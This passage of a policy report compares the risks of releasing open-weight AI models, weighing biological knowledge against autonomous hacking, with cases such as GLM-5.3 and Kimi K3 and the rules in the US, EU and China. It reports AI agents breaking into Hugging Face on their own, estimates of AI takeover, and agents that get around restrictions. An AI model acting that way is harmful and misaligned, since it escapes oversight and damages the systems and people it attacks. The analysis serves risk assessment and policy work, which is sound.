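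His case is weaker on how much models help. He wrote that, according to Anthropic's own measurements, models by mid-2025 were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The large laboratory trial of models from that period found no overall benefit, though it was too small to rule out a doubling.

### Hackers can already automate attacks

In *The Defender's Window*, published in mid-August 2026, Brockman treated the July breach at Hugging Face as a preview of what typical attackers would soon be able to do. OpenAI's agents had broken in on their own by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked login details. He warned that open-weight models with cyber skills only a few months behind the frontier were already available, and that one due at the end of August would probably make the threat grow much faster. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI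 underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes that his link leads to GLM-5.3.

Brockman does not compare hacking with biology, so his post is not evidence that he considers hacking the greater danger overall. He also says little about scale, but a week earlier OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) predicted attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale", some of them fully autonomous. An attacker can run many copies of an agent for little more than the price of the computing. Nobody can copy laboratory work that way, although a contagious pathogen copies itself once someone releases it.

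One reply is that attackers need much more than the weights. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that they would also need software to give the model effective tools, and a lot of hardware. He roughly guessed that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about 100 high-end processors, at around $10,000 a day. (He still found the threat to computer systems "far more tangible" than earlier fears about biology.) His argument is much weaker now, because GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many parameters as Lambert's example, and its smaller version produced a working exploit for about $20 of computing in Anthropic's test.

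After the Hugging Face breach, Epoch AI found that open-weight models did not yet have the cyber capabilities involved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, also suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because Kimi K3 had produced no complete exploits in the joint UK and US test. But Brockman was warning about GLM-5.3, which later built dozens of complete exploits in Anthropic's evaluation.

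The objection that hacking, however common, does limited damage is harder to answer. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that criminals will use open-weight models and that the damage could run to billions of dollars, but he argues that governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He applies similar reasoning to bioterrorism, arguing that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He expects the first small AI-assisted attack to cause a panic and a ban.

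Alexander acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare that nobody may attempt one between those two stages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and that the two stages are a year apart. The chance of a year without an attempt, and so without a warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If AI raised the rate to two attempts a year, that chance would fall to about 14%. Alexander thinks AI will probably make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would get people's attention anyway.

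Another weakness of his argument is that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but would not delete the copies people had already downloaded. If the model behind the small attack could also support a much larger one, the warning would come too late.

### Accepting biological risk to avoid AI takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shares Amodei's concern about biology but does not campaign against releases for that reason. In mid-2025 he estimated that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs with bioweapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average. He compared this with a world in which only closed models had that ability and their developers had good safeguards.

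Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. Covid killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give:

0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 percentage points, or for some of the pandemics to be deadlier than Covid. Nobody can measure a probability this small, and Greenblatt stresses that it depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One critic pointed out that terrorists have ignored many cheap ways to do more damage, and Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of potential bioterrorists substantially lowers the risk.

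Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths, because he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Outside researchers can retrain an open-weight model and examine its internal workings, which may help them learn to control later systems. Wide access also shows the public what AI can do. Greenblatt estimates expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On these figures, a release that prevented one in 16,000 of those deaths would offset a year of biological harm.

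If a release made takeover even slightly more likely, the extra expected deaths could exceed those from biology, which would reverse Greenblatt's conclusion by the same arithmetic. He accepts that open weights could increase the risk of takeover, for instance by helping more groups advance general AI capabilities. The answer therefore depends on whether releases raise or lower that risk, and there is very little evidence on this.

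Another critic replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by releasing small models and keeping the most capable ones closed. Greenblatt says the benefits would shrink substantially if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. He doesn't advocate releasing models with this level of biological capability, because he considers the gain too uncertain to justify the resulting deaths.

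He thinks the danger from what models can teach amateurs may be tolerable for a time, but he would probably oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research considerably, perhaps by 1.5 times, or could survive and spread on their own. Both abilities depend largely on autonomy. He also expects much higher biological risk once models can accelerate weapons research and not only coach amateurs.

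### Open models help defenders too

Twenty-five companies and organisations initially signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable capabilities. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many people can look for weaknesses in an open one.

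Hugging Face's experience after the July breach supports them. The company turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models blocked its analysis of the attack. A software team describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, after Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests.

These refusals resulted partly from policy, since the Trump administration had made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of releasing the US models, according to Platformer. A developer could instead give vetted defenders fuller access to a closed model, which could help them without giving attackers the same tool. OpenAI has such a program, and Brockman tells security teams to apply before they need it. A company that has not applied in advance may have to wait during an emergency, while anyone can download an open-weight model.

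The letter does not mention biology, where its argument is much weaker. A model might help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread. Amodei replied that broad access seems at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and that rigorous testing before release should settle such questions. Testing a model can show what it would let an attacker do, but not how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers would respond.

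*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, focused more on the burden of proof. It argued that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" and that other protections, such as suppliers' controls on dangerous materials, still worked. It found little evidence that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk, and it supported restricting them only if there was specific and compelling evidence of harm.

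In August 2025, OpenAI could not train gpt-oss to break into even easy simulated networks, so "negligible" was a defensible description of open-weight hacking agents. That description doesn't fit GLM-5.3. In biology, the evidence that models help with laboratory work is still thin, so the commentary's view remains more plausible there.

Requiring confident evidence works better for hacking than for biology, though. Cyberattacks are so common that a large increase should show up fairly soon. But if the yearly chance of a pandemic attack rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, there would still be a 99.6% chance of seeing no attack in any given year, so the first proof of the increase could be an attack. The commentary is right that acting without such evidence has drawbacks too, because a risk nobody can measure could justify restricting almost any model, leaving users dependent on a few companies.

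### What divides them

The table compares the assumptions behind these positions.

| Position | Main concern | Who gains most from wide access | Alternative to an open release | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Pandemic weapons, among forms of misuse | Attackers, at least in biology | Closed models with safeguards and monitoring | A separate danger that testing should cover |
| Brockman | Autonomous hacking | Attackers at first, perhaps defenders later | Access for vetted defenders | The July breach is a preview of deliberate attacks |
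| Greenblatt | AI takeover, then pandemics | Bioterrorists and outside safety researchers | Well-guarded closed models | Decides the answer |
| Nvidia and co-signatories | Power in the hands of a few companies | Defenders against hacking | A few closed models that can also fail | Not mentioned |
| AI Frontiers | Dependence on a few companies | Unclear from the evidence of 2025 | Paid access to closed models | Too uncertain to justify restrictions |

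People who compare risks by average deaths will put biology first, while those who ask what will probably go wrong next year will put hacking first. On Greenblatt's estimate, almost every year would pass without an AI-assisted pandemic, and the average of 100,000 deaths would come from the rare year that had one. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional terrorist threats as about equally important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Researchers at Anthropic defend the emphasis on biology by pointing out that a virus can spread far beyond its initial target, unlike weapons with more local effects.

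Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on how quickly defenders can act. In computing, a company can search its own systems before an attacker does and send a fix to every machine at once. When Brockman asked an OpenAI model to check his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. He hopes that AI will write far more secure code and use mathematical proofs to verify it. But his website is simple, and a hospital with old equipment cannot rebuild its systems in an hour. GLM-5.3 has turned published Firefox fixes into attacks before users received the fixes. AI could therefore favour attackers for the next few years and defenders in the long run.

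Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths compares having open-weight models with this ability to having none, so it doesn't measure the effect of one more release. AI Frontiers' claim that open models add little could therefore be true of a particular release even if Greenblatt is right about the total.

Experts' rankings depend more on how much weight they give to loss of control than on any other assumption. It hardly matters to the signatories' argument, but Greenblatt gives it more weight than even a very large number of deaths from biological threats. Alexander also thinks AI takeover is the danger most worth preparing for, because a superintelligent system would try not to give any warning. But he thinks open-weight models add little to that danger as long as they stay about six months behind closed ones, since developers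 would have time to prepare.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that every side has commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Google and OpenAI, which signed Nvidia's letter, depend on selling access to closed ones, as does Anthropic.

### Are knowledge and autonomy merging?

Asking whether knowledge or autonomy matters more may separate two things that are becoming a single capability, since an agent with biological expertise would use both at once. Amodei already considers them together. He says his concern is "not merely fixed or static knowledge" but a model that could guide an average person through weeks or months of work and help when something went wrong. The model would need expertise to diagnose the problem and the ability to keep track of a long project.

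Specialised biology software could connect the two sources of risk. Outsiders currently find it difficult to use. A writer for Transformer who has a PhD in neuroscience struggled to understand an entry in the database of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects people to send such questions to agents, which will run the right tools and explain the results in plain language. Most of these tools are open source and have no safeguards.

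Planning skills also help with parts of an attack that have little to do with biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says researchers understand the operational side of bioweapons less well than the laboratory work. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill hundreds, but it released the liquid so ineffectively on the Tokyo subway that only 14 people died. A general-purpose AI agent might have helped with the logistics, and filtering virology papers out of its training data would not remove that ability.

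When an attack depends on both a model's knowledge and its autonomy, nobody can divide the added risk neatly between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI, 2% with the model's knowledge alone, 3% with its autonomy alone and 6% with both. The separate gains add up to three percentage points, but the combined gain is five, so two points come from the combination. Analysts can still calculate the effect of removing either source. Without the knowledge, the chance falls from 6% to 3%, and without the autonomy it falls to 2%.

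What models know and what they can do on their own are still partly separate. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation scores, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored about 92% on the nearly saturated test of graduate-level science, almost the same as CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2.

Knowledge and autonomous action have also merged further in hacking than in biology. An agent can apply its knowledge of software flaws directly and check at once whether an attack works. In biology, Transformer reports that robotic laboratories cannot yet fully automate complex bioengineering. Even on a computer, the models in one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 could design DNA sequences that assembled correctly or evaded suppliers' screening, but could not reliably design sequences that did both. Until agents can do this design work and have it carried out in a laboratory,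 a model's advice will matter more to a biological attacker than its ability to act alone.

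## How do release decisions and rules weigh the two?

Developers and governments have recently paid more attention to hacking than to biology when judging open-weight releases. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for both in 2025. A year later, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, and the main government assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Rules vary more. The EU treats biological weapons, hacking and loss of control as separate risks, while US pre-release testing focuses on hacking and exempts American open-weight models.

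### Three release decisions

| | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published test results before the weights came out | OpenAI | UK AISI and CAISI | Z.ai |
| What the tests covered | Biology and hacking, after further training | Hacking | Mainly coding and hacking |
| Open-weight baseline | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking (biology only) | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
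| Closed baseline | o3 | The best US models | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others |
| What the results changed | They contributed to the decision to release | Nothing visible | Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks |

OpenAI judged gpt-oss on both absolute and marginal risk. For absolute risk, it used the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The retrained gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. For marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this comparison more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little once the weights were public.

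The study skipped self-improvement, the third capability the framework tracks. Wallace and colleagues considered gpt-oss far from High in that capability and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. They also judged the risk by test scores alone, though they conceded that models can differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to run or retrain. A model that matches its rivals on tests but runs on much cheaper hardware would be available to more attackers.

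Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026).

The assessment could support either side of an argument about the release. It found Kimi K3 far behind the best US models at hacking, the result highlighted in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). But it also found Kimi K3 clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Only the comparison with GLM-5.2 matters for an attacker who could not get past the safeguards on closed models, and the release gave that attacker a more capable hacking model.

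Testing before the release also had practical limits. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber capability on a single benchmark. Shortly before the release, Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that AISI planned to run its full comparison once the weights were public. Those results would come too late to affect the release decision.

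The conditions Moonshot attached to the weights protect its business. The licence requires some hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, as K3.1 Pro's does, and some large products to carry Moonshot's branding, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Neither condition applies to internal use. Moonshot also published tools for running agents at scale, which help legitimate developers and could save an attacker some engineering.

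### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. It published the model's scores at the same time. The table combines figures from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

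| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws (%) | 84.5 | not given | not given | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks (%) | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 130 | not given | not given | 247 | not given |

By these figures, GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as the best closed models but was much worse at turning them into attacks. It still scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so its release added considerably to what attackers could already download. Z.ai trained the model to find flaws but did not set out to more than double its predecessor's score for exploiting them.

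During the delay, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Three of the contributors work for Z.ai and the others for Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, so this is partly the company's own account.

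Z.ai fixed the length of the delay before its partners had finished testing, which suggests that it was preparing for a release it had already decided on. Two weeks is also barely longer than Moonshot's usual gap between offering a model on its servers and publishing the weights. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this gap was 11 days for Kimi K3 and that Moonshot planned 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

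The delay did not cover the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash either. Z.ai published its weights under a permissive licence while still withholding the full model's. Anyone could therefore download a model that was easier to run and, judging by the browser exploit it built in Anthropic's test, already capable of some serious attacks.

Besides waiting, Z.ai helped defenders by publishing a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan the code of people who maintain such projects. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

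### How often developers test for open release

Most developers do not evaluate open-weight models in a way that suits open release. In a May 2026 RAND publication, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4). Of the 37 open-weight model families they checked, all released between January 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

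Tse and colleagues say that a developer evaluating a model for open release should retrain or edit it to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They say the developer should also give outside auditors full access to the weights and compare the results with existing tools and closed models.

The computing required is probably one reason so few developers do this. Casper and colleagues note that retraining and other kinds of tampering need so much computing that such tests are hard to run on many models. Even OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain each model it compared with gpt-oss, so it did not retrain them.

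Given RAND's review, nobody could base an estimate of marginal risk for most of these families on the developer's own evaluations. Failing the review does not show that a model is dangerous, since a weak model may not need expensive tests. The review ended before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out, so it does not cover their developers' evaluations of those models.

### Small increases that add up

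A developer can find that every release adds little risk, and the total can still become large. Suppose each release raises an attacker's chance of success by a proportion *g* over the previous one. After *n* releases the chance is:

P(n) = P(0) × (1 + g)^n

If *g* is 10%, ten releases multiply the chance by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, so an attacker who started with a 2% chance ends up with a 5.2% chance. A rule that allows any release that raises the chance by less than 15% would allow all ten. A rule that forbids any release that takes the chance above 4% would stop the eighth.

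Measurement error makes the problem worse. CAISI's science scores for GLM-5.2 had a standard error of about two points. If each new model scored two points higher than the last, developers could honestly report no significant difference every time, even though ten such increases would add up to 20 points.

After concluding that gpt-oss added little risk, Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open-weight releases could gradually raise risk to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements". Their warning qualifies the broad consensus that the *International AI Safety Report* described in January 2025, which was to judge openness by marginal risk.

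An absolute threshold solves the problem of a rising baseline because it stays fixed. It also lets a developer say in advance what it would not release, before it has spent money on a model and wants to publish it.

The main objection is that refusing a single release achieves little when an equally capable model is already public. In the invented example from the start of this report, a release added $13 million a year to expected harm. If another company would publish an equally capable model three months later, refusing the release would prevent only about $3.3 million of harm. If such a model were already available, refusing would prevent almost no harm, and users would lose any benefits the new model offered.

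This objection is strong for one company acting alone but much weaker for developers as a group. If every developer observed the same threshold, none would publish the first model to cross it, and the harm would not occur. Özcan and colleagues point out that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. An absolute threshold is therefore most useful before any open-weight model has crossed it. After that, marginal risk is the better guide to whether the next release makes things worse.

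A series of small increases could go unnoticed more easily in knowledge than in hacking ability, which has recently risen in jumps that are easy to detect by comparing a model with the previous one. Z.ai found such a jump in GLM-5.3 and published the weights anyway, so the difficulty there was deciding what to do about it.

### US policy

In a July 2024 report, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict those then available. It judged the evidence too limited either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. President Biden had commissioned the report in a 2023 executive order that also set reporting requirements for advanced AI developers. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

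Trump's own order on testing followed in June 2026. Companies may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. An earlier draft had said 90 days. The order rules out mandatory approval, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* explains.

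The government chooses which models it wants to see based on their hacking ability. The order requires several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for identifying advanced cyber capabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the order should apply only to models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". A model that greatly improved on biology but not on hacking would apparently not be covered. CAISI still tests some models on biology, including GLM-5.2.

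In August the administration went further and exempted open-weight models made by US companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go through the voluntary testing.

This exemption is hard to justify by the risk of a single release. A developer can still fix or withdraw a closed model if a test misses something, so 30 days of testing would be more valuable for a model that nobody can recall. The best argument for the exemption is probably that open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so testing the strongest closed models gives the government an early look at what open-weight models will soon be able to do. This argument fails when an open-weight model catches up, as GLM-5.3 did at finding flaws, according to Z.ai's own figures. But GLM-5.3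 is Chinese, so including American open-weight models in a voluntary US programme would not have affected it.

The policy may still change. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* reported that an unnamed official in July left open further executive action on open models. By mid-August, the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them, according to Axios.

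Export controls show how much more power a government has over closed models than open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. A similar order could not have switched off the open-weight model Kimi K3, because people already had copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

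### The EU and China

The EU comes closest to weighing knowledge and autonomy separately. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. The Code treats four risks separately: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer that follows it cannot use a reassuring result in biology as evidence about hacking, or vice versa.

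Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt. Tse and colleagues list the main duties as evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. The last two suit closed models better, because a developer often won't hear about an incident involving a downloaded copy, and protecting the weights from theft makes little difference once they are public. The Code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after an open release, according to Özcan and colleagues. It therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

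Someone who changes a model enough to alter its general capabilities or its systemic risk can become its legal provider and take on the developer's duties. This rule is sensible for a company that turns an open-weight model into a stronger agent, but it is unlikely to affect a criminal who removes a model's refusals in private.

China's binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say they focus mostly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on the dangers of advanced models. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has since addressed open models in a separate governance framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses.

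Prohibiting a use does not prevent it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. A list of prohibited uses can guide honest companies, and it may make prosecution easier when investigators can identify the user.

### Lower thresholds and tiered release

Tse and colleagues propose that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Their framework, from November 2026, considers four things together:

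- where and how people will run the model
- who might misuse it
- what the model could do after someone retrains it
- how well society can withstand the resulting harm

Open release makes the first three worse, because a developer can't choose its users or stop them from changing the model.

An example with invented numbers shows how this lowers the threshold. Suppose a company accepts up to $10 million a year of expected harm, and a model would cause $30 million without monitoring. If monitoring a closed version stops 75% of the harm, $7.5 million remains and the company can offer the model. An open-weight version would be acceptable only if the model were at most a third as dangerous. But if monitoring stopped only 20% of the harm, $24 million would remain and the closed version would be unacceptable too. The argument for a lower threshold therefore depends on how well the controls on closed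 models work.

The framework then places each model in one of three zones. A developer can release the weights of a green-zone model in full if retrained versions would also be acceptably safe. The developer should restrict the release of a yellow-zone model or release it gradually, for instance to vetted researchers first, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, only the rest of society can still respond.

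Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, and the yellow zone describes Z.ai's approach fairly well. However, a restricted release manages risk only while the restrictions last, and after two weeks GLM-5.3 was as open as any green-zone model. Temporary restrictions reduce the risk after they end only if something changes in the meantime, such as the number of unfixed flaws.

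The framework also has a version of the problem with small increases. It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, a model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills would qualify for the lighter measures while remaining just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the total risk has grown.

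Tse and colleagues' framework leaves out the ways an open release might affect loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed ones do. That fairly describes the incidents so far, most of which involved closed agents. But nobody appears to have published a full self-replication test of the strongest open-weight models, so little evidence could have emerged. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control if new evidence warrants it, but by then people would already have the weights of the models that provided the evidence.

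Özcan and colleagues, in a July 2025 report that appeared as a preprint in February 2026, put more of the burden on developers. They propose tiered release, in which openness depends on demonstrated safety and developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. The AI Frontiers commentary argued the opposite, that there should be specific evidence of harm before any restriction.

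The choice between these standards matters most for autonomy. A developer that has filtered its training data can offer some evidence that its model has less dangerous knowledge. But nobody has shown a lasting way to limit what a released agent can do, so a strict version of the tiered proposal could keep the most capable agents closed indefinitely, even to defenders. Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow their own safety policies. A rule based on demonstrated safety would need independent evaluators with access to the weights.

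### What each source calls for

A developer has to deal with dangerous knowledge early, because if its final tests reveal a problem, it can't filter the training data without training the model again. A release decision in biology therefore depends heavily on choices the developer made months before.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the other main response to dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by DNA suppliers as one way to make society more resilient. Screening works regardless of which model an attacker used, even if someone has restored the knowledge filtered out of it. It does not cover attackers who get their materials elsewhere, and it will have to improve as agents get better at designing sequences that evade it.

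Autonomy needs to be tested later and more often than knowledge. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training data, post-training, tools or method of release. For example, GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2, so older test results were still a reasonable guide to its scientific knowledge, but they would have been badly wrong about its hacking ability.

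Staged release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same agent. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders work. If they fixed half of the remaining known flaws every month, 71% would still be open after two weeks, but only about 6% after four months. That rate is invented, but GLM-5.3 did trail the best closed models at hacking by about four months. Most of the time defenders had before its release therefore came from that gap, and Z.ai's delay added little. Defenders could use that time only if they had access to the closed models, so giving vetted defenders early access may matter more than a short delay.

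Delaying a release by two weeks, or even four months, would do almost nothing to reduce biological risk. A developer worried about biological knowledge would have to wait until DNA screening and other defences had improved, which could take years, or remove that knowledge from the training data before training.

A staged release could also reveal unintended behaviour. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch how ordinary users' agents behave and withdraw the model if those agents repeatedly get around restrictions. This would reduce the risk of losing control only if the developer were willing to cancel the release of the weights.

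Tse and colleagues suggest that hosting companies and the websites that distribute models should check customers' identities and monitor use after a release. This would work better for the largest models than for smaller ones such as GLM-5.3-Flash, so a staged release has to cover the smaller versions too.
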